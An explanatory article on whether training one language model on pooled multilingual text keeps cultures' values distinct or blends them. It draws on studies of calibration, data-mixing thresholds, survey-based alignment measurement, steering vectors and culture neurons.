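# Does training one model on every culture's data keep their values distinct or average them?

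## What it means for a model to keep or average cultural values

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers build each one by training a neural network on text pooled from many societies. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing* that Gemini was trained on 140 languages and Qwen3, a Chinese model, on 119. The people who wrote this text disagree, both within and between societies, about God, abortion, obedience to authority and much else. A single model might learn that two societies tend to answer a question differently, and answer each accordingly. Or it might give everyone the same answer, either a compromise or the answer of whichever society wrote the most.

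*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways culture appears in text: the form and style of language, the background knowledge a community shares, the topics it cares to discuss, and its values, meaning what it holds to be good or bad. The worry about averaging concerns values. A model can write flawless Danish and still give American answers to moral questions, so skill in a language is only indirect evidence of whether the model reflects its speakers' values.

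### How training turns text into answers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it answers questions the same way, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. Cross-entropy loss scores each prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. If that probability was 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss over all the text.

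Because confident mistakes cost so much, the formula has a consequence for opinions. Suppose that many writers answer the same yes-or-no question, that a share *p* of them answer yes, and that nothing in the surrounding text tells the two camps apart. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The model does best by being exactly as divided as the writers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, rely on this property when they argue that cross-entropy pushes a model to give each answer in proportion to the people who gave it. They treat the match as approximate, since a model can overfit its training text and nearby words can hint at the answer. The property may also extend beyond single words. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers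 a theory of why models trained with this loss can be calibrated over the meaning of whole answers, which is to say that their probabilities match observed frequencies.

Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Post-training starts with instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions with suitable responses. It usually also includes learning from human preferences, which rewards favoured answers but does not inherently train the model to match how often each answer occurs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct before reinforcement learning, but matched less closely afterwards.

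Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to train on. The share of training examples that comes from one language, source or culture is its mixture weight. If developers don't adjust the weights, the weights reflect the available text, most of which is in a few languages.

### One question, two cultures

A hypothetical example will help show how averaging can arise or fail to arise. Suppose 90% of a model's training text comes from culture A and 10% from culture B. On some question, 20% of A's writers answer yes, and 80% of B's writers do.

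Put the question to the model with no hint of who is asking. The probability of "yes" that minimises the loss is the average of the two cultures' answers, weighted by how much text each supplies:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The model answers yes 26% of the time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the general rule that a population's distribution of answers is the average of its groups' distributions, weighted by each group's share. The 26% figure is accurate for the pool, but it is 6 points from A's rate and 54 points from B's. Equal mixture weights would move it to 50%, 30 points from both.

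Those percentages assume that the program samples, drawing answers at random according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most likely answer instead, it outputs "no" every time, because "no" has a probability of 74% and "yes" has 26%. This last step removes "yes", which is B's usual answer and the answer of a fifth of A's writers, without changing the model's probabilities.

If the prompt also shows that the question comes from B, for example by naming the country, a model that has learned how B's writers differ minimises its loss by giving "yes" 80% of the time. Always choosing the most likely answer would then give "yes" every time, which suits most of B but leaves out the fifth who disagree. With the same training text and the same loss, the best share of "yes" answers is 26% without the cue and 80% with it, so training on an average loss does not by itself produce average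 values.

Real cues are often weaker than a country's name. Suppose an expression appears in 60% of B's texts and 10% of A's. Because A writes nine times as much as B, only 40% of the texts containing the expression come from B, and the best prediction after seeing it is 44% yes. A model that responds this way may have learned B's values well, but the prompt doesn't contain enough information to show that they apply.

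A cue is also useless if the model never learned the difference. A model's size limits how much information it can store, which is called its capacity, and B's answers take up capacity that the model could use for the rest of the text. When B is small, learning its answers reduces the loss only slightly, and the argument for dilution starts from this point. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a related failure, "representation disparity", in which training for the best average performance across examples makes the model perform poorly for minority groups.

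A trained model could therefore do one of three things. It may keep each culture's values and express those that fit the context. It may blend them, giving the same weighted mixture of all cultures' answers whichever culture the prompt indicates. Or it may show majority replacement, giving the largest group's answer even when the prompt indicates another group. In the two-culture example, the chance of a "yes" in each case would be as follows.

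| Outcome | No cue | Cue for A | Cue for B | Likeliest answer with a cue for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values kept by context | 26% | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| Blending | 26% | 26% | 26% | No |
| Majority replacement | 20% | 20% | 20% | No |

Asking the question without a cue does not distinguish a model that keeps both sets of values from one that blends them. Blending is even harder to distinguish from majority replacement, because the two differ by only six points here and look identical to anyone who records only the most likely answer.

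### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether any of these outcomes counts as a success depends on what people want from the model. Sorensen and colleagues define three goals, all of which they call pluralism:

- **Steerable pluralism** is the ability to answer faithfully from a named group's perspective when the context calls for it.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as a chosen population does.
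- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

The blending model in the table is distributionally pluralistic with respect to the pooled writers, because 26% of them answer yes, but it cannot be steered. A model that keeps values by context can be steered, and it also matches the distribution within each culture. Whatever a model does when asked for a single answer, it could still show Overton pluralism by explaining in one paragraph why most writers in A answer no and most in B answer yes.

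Each goal has drawbacks, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Steering by group can reduce people to stereotypes. Matching a population requires someone to choose the population, and it reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Listing every reasonable view risks false balance. Steerable pluralism is the most direct test of whether a model averages values, provided that researchers check its answers against those of real people. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model's answers can change sharply when a group is named and still misrepresent the group's members.

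### Putting survey questions to a model

For data on real people, most researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS), a survey of national samples on religion, family, politics and morality that has run since 1981. Its seventh wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). That wave had 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). An eighth wave began in January 2024, but recent studies of models still mostly use the seventh.

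A typical survey question asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers give the model the question and the scale, ask for a number, and either repeat the prompt many times or read off the probability of each possible answer. Some also add a cue, such as the name of a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 language-country pairings to test whether naming a country moves the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models closer to those of people in that country.

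The next step is to score cultural alignment, which is how closely the model's answers match those of a surveyed population. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using the similar European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times, kept the model's most common answer, and measured its distance on the scale from each respondent's answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to read, but keeping only the most common answer would record the 26% model above as a plain "no". When Wightman and colleagues reran their analysis with the variation included, their main findings held.

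Other scores compare whole distributions. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, converts a model's probabilities for the possible answers into a distribution, averages over several wordings of the question, and computes how far the result diverges from people's answers in each country. Sorensen and colleagues also favour comparing distributions. Means can hide differences in values. A country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 10 has the same mean as a country where half choose 5 and half choose 6, even though their values differ.

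These measurements can change with the wording of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value questions to twelve models in 30 wordings and also repeated one wording with different random seeds. In 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%), the variation from wording and chance exceeded the spread between models. That failure rate is partly a product of the test, since models that resemble each other will fail it even if each is fairly steady. It is harder to blame the test for another result, in which changing the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of world cultures, about as far as some countries lie from one another. A gap of a few points between two models, or between blending and majority replacement, therefore deserves little weight unless the researchers varied their wording.

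Wightman and colleagues warn that models' training text probably includes World Values Survey questions and published results, so a good score may reflect memorization of the survey. They also cite research that casts doubt on whether the survey's value scales measure the same thing in every country.

### Countries, languages and the minorities inside them

Nearly all of this research treats a country or a language as a culture, though neither matches a culture well. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that English speakers do not share a single worldview, and that the Nordic countries share a fairly uniform culture across several languages. A developer who gives every language equal weight may therefore still represent cultures unequally, because some speakers of each language produce a disproportionate share of its text.

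National borders have a similar problem, since some have little to do with shared customs. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) gives the example of modern Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. The paper pools 558 studies of work-related values and finds that about 80% of the variation lies within countries.

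That figure is less damaging than it sounds. If 28% of people in one country and 72% in another of equal size answer yes to a question, most observers would call that a deep cultural divide. Yet about 80% of the variation in answers lies within the two countries, because each contains many people on both sides. A country's name can therefore be an informative cue but a poor description of any one citizen. The European results fit this reading. Wightman and colleagues compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents and found that country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the differences in how well a model matched individuals, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics together explained considerably more than either alone.

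Such comparisons can easily miss minorities within a country. In the same study, Muslims had the lowest alignment of any social group, 0.035 below the average on the 0-to-1 scale, and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority also scored below average. These gaps are small compared with the 0.09 gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, but a national average would hide them. Wu and Bodhwani construct an extreme case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' answers matches the national figure of 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

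The WVS can only partly fill this gap. Its rules call for an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, so a minority that makes up 2% of the population would contribute about 24 respondents. National teams only have to translate the questionnaire into languages that at least 15% of the population speak. Members of smaller language groups may have to answer in another language, if they take part at all. A model trained on pooled text also has the fewest examples of these groups' values to learn from.

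## The view that a shared model dilutes minority cultures

A group with few examples normally has little influence on training, which lowers the average loss over examples, not over groups. A group that wrote 1% of the examples has roughly 1% of the influence on that average, so a model can serve the group badly while its overall score barely changes. The studies that Hershcovich and colleagues cite found this problem by race, gender and age, not by culture, but the argument doesn't depend on the kind of group.

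Some people expect a shared model to dilute minority cultures partly because its capacity is limited. They argue that training will use that capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most, which may leave out a small culture's values.

### What a model gains by telling two cultures apart

In the two-culture example, 20% of A's writers and 80% of B's answer yes. Suppose every prompt names the culture. A model could ignore the name and give everyone the blended answer, or it could learn to use the name and match each culture. Measured in bits (the same loss as before, but with logarithms to base 2), using the name lowers the average loss per question by

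H(0.2(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*) − (1 − *w*)H(0.2) − *w*H(0.8),

where *w* is B's mixture weight. H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the lowest average loss possible when a share *p* of writers answer yes and nothing tells the two camps apart.

| B's mixture weight | Blended chance of "yes" | Average saving from using the name | Extra loss on B's questions if the model blends |
|---|---|---|---|
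| 10% | 26% | 0.105 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1% | 20.6% | 0.012 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 0.1% | 20.06% | 0.0012 bits | 1.20 bits |

Each tenfold cut in B's share cuts the average saving about tenfold. The blend also moves towards A's answer, so the harm to B grows as the training pressure to correct it weakens. At 0.1%, blending is practically the same as majority replacement. Storing B's answer takes about the same capacity throughout, so the saving per unit of capacity falls as B's share shrinks. If training averaged over the two cultures instead of over examples, the saving would be 0.28 bits however little B wrote.

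Even 0.0012 bits is a saving, though, so a model with spare capacity would still do better by learning the difference. Whether B loses out depends on how much the model could save by using that capacity for something else.

### A threshold in invented biographies

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition using facts rather than cultures. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They used templates to turn these details into sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is St. Louis, MO." They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a huge collection of web text, and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. To test each model, they gave it the start of a sentence and counted the fact as learned only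 if the model completed the sentence exactly.

One might expect a model to learn more facts steadily as their share of the text rises. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, did nothing of the kind:

| Mixture weight of the biographies | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

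Random guessing would score 0.4%, so the model had learned almost nothing even when biographies made up a quarter of its training text. These figures are averages over three runs, which differed by only a few points. A similar jump appeared in the loss, so the jump doesn't come just from counting exact answers.

A model with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% or less of its training data, and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. This threshold isn't directly comparable to the smaller model's, because the larger model had 1.28 million biographies to learn, four times as many. When Gu and colleagues kept the biographies and their share of the data fixed and varied only model size, accuracy stayed near zero in the small models and then jumped above 60%. The jump came at a smaller model size when biographies made up a larger share of the data.

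At a 20% share, longer training barely helped. The researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long, or about 200 repetitions. Both models' accuracy stayed near zero. As the share fell, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion, then exponentially or faster.

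Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump. Those runs were short, at 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, and used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies. They suggest that thresholds aren't limited to tiny models, but they don't show where the threshold would be in a large model after full training.

### Why facts can vanish instead of fading

Lack of capacity doesn't explain these failures. The five random facts about each person contain about 46 bits of information, so 320,000 biographies contain roughly 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the 70-million-parameter model would have capacity for about 140 million bits.

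They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who fills limited space with whatever is worth most per unit of space. If *r* is the mixture weight of the biographies and *p* is the chance that a given fact appears in a random biography example, using one bit of capacity on that fact lowers the average loss by *rp*.

The model could instead use the bit for web text. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *C* + *AM*^−α, where *C*, *A* and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. One more bit then lowers the average loss by (1 − *r*)α*AM*^−(α+1). This reduction shrinks as capacity grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns in web text first.

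An ideal model therefore devotes all its capacity to web text until the return drops to *rp*. A model too small to reach that point stores no biographies at all, even if they would fit. Past that point every biography fact is a better buy than more web text, and since all of them are equally valuable, further capacity goes to them until the model has stored the lot. When *r* is small, the critical mixture weight is proportional to

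1 / (*pM*^(α+1)).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the model's size divides the critical weight by the same factor. To test it, the researchers made some biographies more frequent than others and looked for the rarest ones that models of different sizes could learn. The fitted exponent was 1.152, compared with the 1.283 predicted from the loss on web text. At the fitted exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

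The dilution argument is most worrying when this theory is applied to cultures. A small culture's distinctive answers could all fall below the threshold, and a developer who doubled the culture's share of the training data might see no improvement.

The 25% figure is not a quota that a culture must meet, however. The threshold applies to how often each fact appears, and in that experiment 320,000 people had to divide the quarter among them. In the test of the power law, biographies made up only 1% of the training text, yet models still learned the most frequent ones. A culture with 1% of the text could likewise keep its best-known norms and lose its obscure ones. (Gu and colleagues' remedies exploit this by making each fact more frequent.)

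### Are norms like biographies?

A person's birthplace helps predict text only where someone mentions it, but a norm about obeying one's parents can shape novels, advice columns and court rulings. The norm may therefore recur often enough to pass the threshold even if few people state it outright.

Average attitudes also take little space to store. If recording how a country answers one World Values Survey question takes a generous 50 bits, all 259 questions for all 64 countries in the seventh wave would need about 830,000 bits, a small fraction of what the invented biographies required. Recognising when a norm applies takes more than storing a percentage, but lack of space alone is unlikely to stop a model from storing each country's averages.

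Norms are also related to one another, unlike the facts in the invented biographies, which were designed to be independent. A society's views on divorce, for example, offer some clue to its views on abortion. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used small models and a table of real companies to test whether related facts take less capacity to store. Models memorised a company's type and its type code better together than separately. But when the researchers reversed a fact, asking for the company instead of its registration number, it took as much capacity as an unrelated fact. So did facts that follow from others by simple arithmetic, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. A model may therefore store related norms more efficiently only when writers express them in similar ways.

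*CultureForest* (2026) reports that models can partly infer correct answers about cultural norms without the relevant explicit knowledge, and that larger models do this better. But the threshold remains even when a model can infer answers. Gu and colleagues also trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points. One model reached 60% accuracy after seeing under 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a method rather than a list of answers. Accuracy still jumped suddenly as the share of examples or the model's size increased.

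The theory also leaves out the large overlap between cultures, which could help minority cultures. Gu and colleagues assume for simplicity that biographies and web text contain no overlapping information. But much of what a model learns about families or religion from A's text will help it predict B's, so it needs extra capacity only for the differences. This overlap does not protect the values on which B differs from A.

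Real text probably blurs the threshold too, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, because it mixes easy and hard facts of every frequency. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts during pretraining, found that models recalled frequent facts better but also learned some that had appeared only one to ten times during part of training. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list scholarly references on topics ranging from popular to obscure. Accuracy followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and a larger model could make up for a rarer topic. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Individual facts may still have sharp thresholds that the average hides, but the smooth curve suggests that a model is less likely to lose an entire culture suddenly.

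### Whether larger models solve the problem

If the power law holds for norms, dilution should ease as models grow. Gu and colleagues found signs of this outside their own experiments. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

However, a model that has stored a fact may still fail to use it when the context calls for it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on a situation much like the two-culture example. Pairs of prompts shared most of their words but contained different markers, and each marker had a different correct answer. One marker was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. When given the rarer marker, models often produced the more common marker's answer, which is the error behind majority replacement.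 The error became more frequent as the imbalance grew and as the marker became shorter relative to the surrounding words, and a country's name is very short relative to a long prompt.

The same error became more frequent in larger models, which seems to contradict the hopeful reading of the power law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress more and so merge rare patterns into common ones. But they tested whether a small cue can override a strong habit, whereas Gu and colleagues tested whether a model stores a rare fact. A model needs both abilities to answer as B. The overshadowing experiments used meaningless strings and artificial facts, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't establish that today's much larger models handle cultures worse, but they make it unsafe to assume that size alone will fix the problem.

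*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because larger models generally did better on French trivia but still had a gap between encyclopedic subjects such as history and everyday ones such as music and films.

### What direct tests on culture have found

The decisive experiment would vary one culture's share of the pretraining text, hold everything else fixed, and measure how well the model learned that culture's norms. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) say they don't know how much cultural data a model needs.

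They did establish how unevenly cultures appear in training text. They took 10,000 documents per language (100,000 for English) from CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web text, and used a model to label the places each document describes. Even though every language except English contributed the same number of documents, a few places dominated. Only one African and one South American location made the top 50. Coverage was also uneven within languages. Among Spanish documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% concerned Spain and 4% Chile.

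Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, came closer to linking such shares with what a model learns. They prompted OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, to complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality was probably eating or wearing. They collected 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures, then searched the training text for documents connecting each item in the completions to each culture.

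The researchers could trace more items to such ties for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any traceable items of clothing. Items from well-documented cultures also appeared in answers about others, as when the model described South Koreans wearing kimonos. Generic items such as T-shirts and chicken made up 91% of the clothing answers and 79% of the food answers.

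A T-shirt is often a correct guess, so what looks like dilution here may be accurate. The results also concern objects, not values, and they are correlations from one model. Cultures with more text may differ in other ways, such as having cuisines better known abroad.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. They compared the estimates with ratings from 25,422 people, most of them students.

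The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. Shrinkage on that scale would reduce the 60-point gap between A and B to less than 30 points, which is well short of complete blending, where no gap would remain. The models' ratings of different scenarios within a society varied more than people's did, so the shrinkage didn't come simply from avoiding extreme numbers. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

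It is harder to show that a shortage of text caused this. Errors were larger for less developed societies, which probably supply less of the training text. But most, and sometimes all, of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. A model that pulls every society towards a common profile will make its largest errors on unusual societies, however much text they supply.

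The differences between behaviours fit the dilution argument better. All four models were better at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, the models' performance depends on how often writers spell out a particular norm as well as how much they write. The researchers did not test this against training text, and they could not tell whether the models lacked knowledge of the societies or the prompts failed to bring it out. Dilution would mean that the knowledge is missing, but if the prompts were the problem, the models may hold more cultural detail than their answers show.

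## The view that one model can hold many cultures side by side

The opposing view relies on the same training loss as the dilution argument. In the two-culture example, naming B raised the share of "yes" answers that minimizes that loss from 26% to 80%, so one culture's norm dilutes the other's only where nothing in the text distinguishes them.

The same reasoning extends to any number of cultures. Let *s*(*x*) be the share of the training text with context *x*, *P*ₓ the writers' distribution of answers in that context, and *Q*ₓ the model's. The average loss is the sum, over all contexts, of

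*s*(*x*) × [H(*P*ₓ) + D(*P*ₓ, *Q*ₓ)].

H, as before, is the lowest loss possible. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model and the writers, and is zero only when their distributions are equal. Each context has its own mismatch, and a model with usable cues and enough capacity can in principle bring them all to zero at once. Because B's share is small, errors about B add little to the total loss, but the loss on B is still lowest when the model matches B's writers.

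### A model as a collection of perspectives

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) describe a model as a superposition of many perspectives, a term from quantum physics, where a particle can be in several states at once until someone measures it. In their view, a model has no values of its own to discover, because each prompt brings out one of these perspectives.

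Researchers gave ChatGPT questionnaires about personal and cultural values after unrelated material, such as a chat about chess, a question formatted as code or a paragraph about reggae. Nearly all the scores shifted. For instance, the answers were more indulgent after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. Many shifts were larger than those psychologists find in people over eight years of early adulthood.

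The researchers also told 16 models to answer as someone who prized particular values, then measured how far the scores for those values exceeded the rest on a 0-to-1 scale. The best result was 0.68 for personal values and 0.28 for cultural ones, and several models scored about zero. The prompts named the values themselves, such as "high individualism", so success shows that a model can express different values on request, but not that it knows which society holds them. A model whose values change after a paragraph about reggae may contain many perspectives without attaching them to the right contexts.

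In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether training can strengthen that attachment. They trained pairs of models on the same English-language news from four continents. For one model in each pair, they put every article's web address, country and continent above the text, and they gave the other only the article. The researchers then asked both models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and included the location. They counted how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for each of two countries.

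The labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in the model with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% in the model with 3 billion. The larger size helped far more than the labels did. Labels also helped a single model predict news from every continent, though it remained slightly worse than models trained on one continent. This gap is weak evidence of competition between regions, because each single-continent model was trained on much more text from its own continent.

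Most of these questions concern institutions rather than values. On outside tests, the labelled 3-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points on questions from international opinion surveys and 5.1 on judgements about social norms. Its gain on a test built from the World Values Survey was not statistically significant.

### Measuring what a cue brings out

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual colour in Japan, when asked what colour a pumpkin is there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*.

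The questions used to measure this gap each have one American answer and one answer local to Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some are about which name or city is more likely to be the user's, and others are about food, customs or laws. The gap is a model's accuracy on English questions that begin with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", minus its accuracy on questions in the local language without such a statement.

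Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version. Adding one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", made the gap much smaller.

Part of the gap may reflect language skill, since the two conditions differ in language as well as in the cue. That could help explain the largest gap, 68 points, which came from a small model answering in Bengali. But naming the United States also improved answers to English questions, where the language didn't change. Some of the errors were also reasonable, such as GPT-4o declining to answer 64% of the city questions when it had no information about where the user lived.

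Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside Gemma 2 9B. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts that included the user's country, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without it. The difference is called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations while the model processes a new question pushes the model towards the local answer without changing the prompt.

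With only two options, the vector might just have pushed the model away from the American answer. The researchers repeated the test with five options, one from each country, so guessing would score 20%. They also tried a "universal" vector, the average of the other countries' vectors.

| Country | Local language only | Universal vector added | Country's own vector added | Country stated in the prompt |
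|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 29% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 57% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 44% | 53% | 84% |

The last column is the best evidence in this experiment that one model can hold several cultures' answers. Steering recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy for Bangladesh but only an eighth for France, even though the researchers picked the layer and strength that worked best for each country. The universal vector partly worked, which suggests that the model has a general mechanism for giving local answers, separate from its knowledge of any one country.

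Naming the country in the prompt made responses more similar and, by GPT-4o's ratings, more stereotypical. The researchers asked for 30 responses to each of 24 open-ended requests, such as a bedtime story, and measured how similar the responses were. For Gemma 2 9B in Turkish, average similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.43 when the prompt named the country, but only to 0.41 with steering. The Turkish stereotype score rose from 0.003 to 0.222 with the country in the prompt, but only to 0.103 with steering. In French, however, steering produced more stereotypes than naming the country did.

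The steered responses also confused neighbouring cultures. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model described as a dance from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. Though anecdotal, these examples suggest that steering can produce answers from the right region but the wrong country.

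### Culture neurons

If a model stores cultures separately, researchers might be able to find the parts responsible and switch them off. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for these parts among individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer. They recorded how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in six languages and converted each neuron's rates into shares, *p*, that add up to 1. They calculated the entropy of these shares, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when a neuron is active mainly for one language. They classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons.

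They found culture neurons the same way, using proverbs, survey answers, literature and other cultural material from the six language communities. They then removed any that were also language neurons, which left 56.7% of the culture neurons on average. The researchers called these "pure".

Setting a culture's neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting that culture's texts but barely affected their predictions of other cultures' texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the pure neurons accounted for about 76% of this decline. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero had almost no effect.

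Culture and language are less securely separated than the word "pure" implies. A neuron that narrowly missed the 1% cut-off for language could still count as purely cultural. The cultural texts also included slang and poetry, which Wikipedia mostly lacks, so a neuron that responds to informal Danish might be mistaken for one that encodes Danish culture. Predicting a culture's texts is also a different task from answering questions about its norms.

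Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used a method tied more closely to answers. They estimated how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if a given neuron were turned off, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the probability's sensitivity to that activation. The questions covered food, work and sport in 16 countries. To exclude neurons that only help with multiple-choice tests, they subtracted each neuron's score on versions with the question removed. They also discarded neurons that respond to country names in simple reading exercises.

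Under 1% of neurons passed these filters as "culture-general", meaning useful for many cultures. The researchers switched them off in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and tested it on new material:

| Test | Guessing | Intact model | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge on other topics | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Etiquette | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
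| Predicting World Values Survey answers | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The model lost much of its cultural knowledge but kept its ability to recognise paraphrases. The evidence on values is weaker. Across six models, the World Values Survey score fell by a statistically significant amount in only three and rose slightly in two others.

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to eight countries. Switching off the Mexico neurons harmed answers about Mexico the most and, on average, answers about Spain the second most. Related cultures therefore seem to share neurons. This could help a small culture that has a well-documented neighbour, but it could also explain why steering confuses the two. The country-specific pattern was much less clear for etiquette.

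The two studies disagree about where culture neurons are. Namazifard and Galke found them mostly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the lower and middle layers. Yamamoto's team could not reproduce the earlier result on Gemma 3, where switching off the neurons selected by the earlier method hardly changed the answers. They suspect that those neurons respond to typical word patterns. Both studies found that damage to a few neurons can have selective effects, but neither shows that a model stores each society's values separately.

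### How much space many languages need

A model that can hold a few cultures might not be able to hold thousands. Multilingual models can suffer from the "curse of multilinguality", the finding that adding languages to a model of fixed size can eventually worsen its performance in each one. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that one kind of space, the embedding space, need not run out as languages are added.

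Their theorem concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or longer texts inside a model. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers, and a small angle between two points means that their meanings are similar. A perfect multilingual space must satisfy three conditions:

- Every language ranks the similarities between concepts in the same way. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", the German *Hund* must be closer to *Katze* than to *bellen*.
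- Every word is closer to its translations than to a word for any other concept in any language.
- All points stay at least a fixed angle apart, however many languages there are. Without this rule, a model could put every translation of "dog" on the same point.

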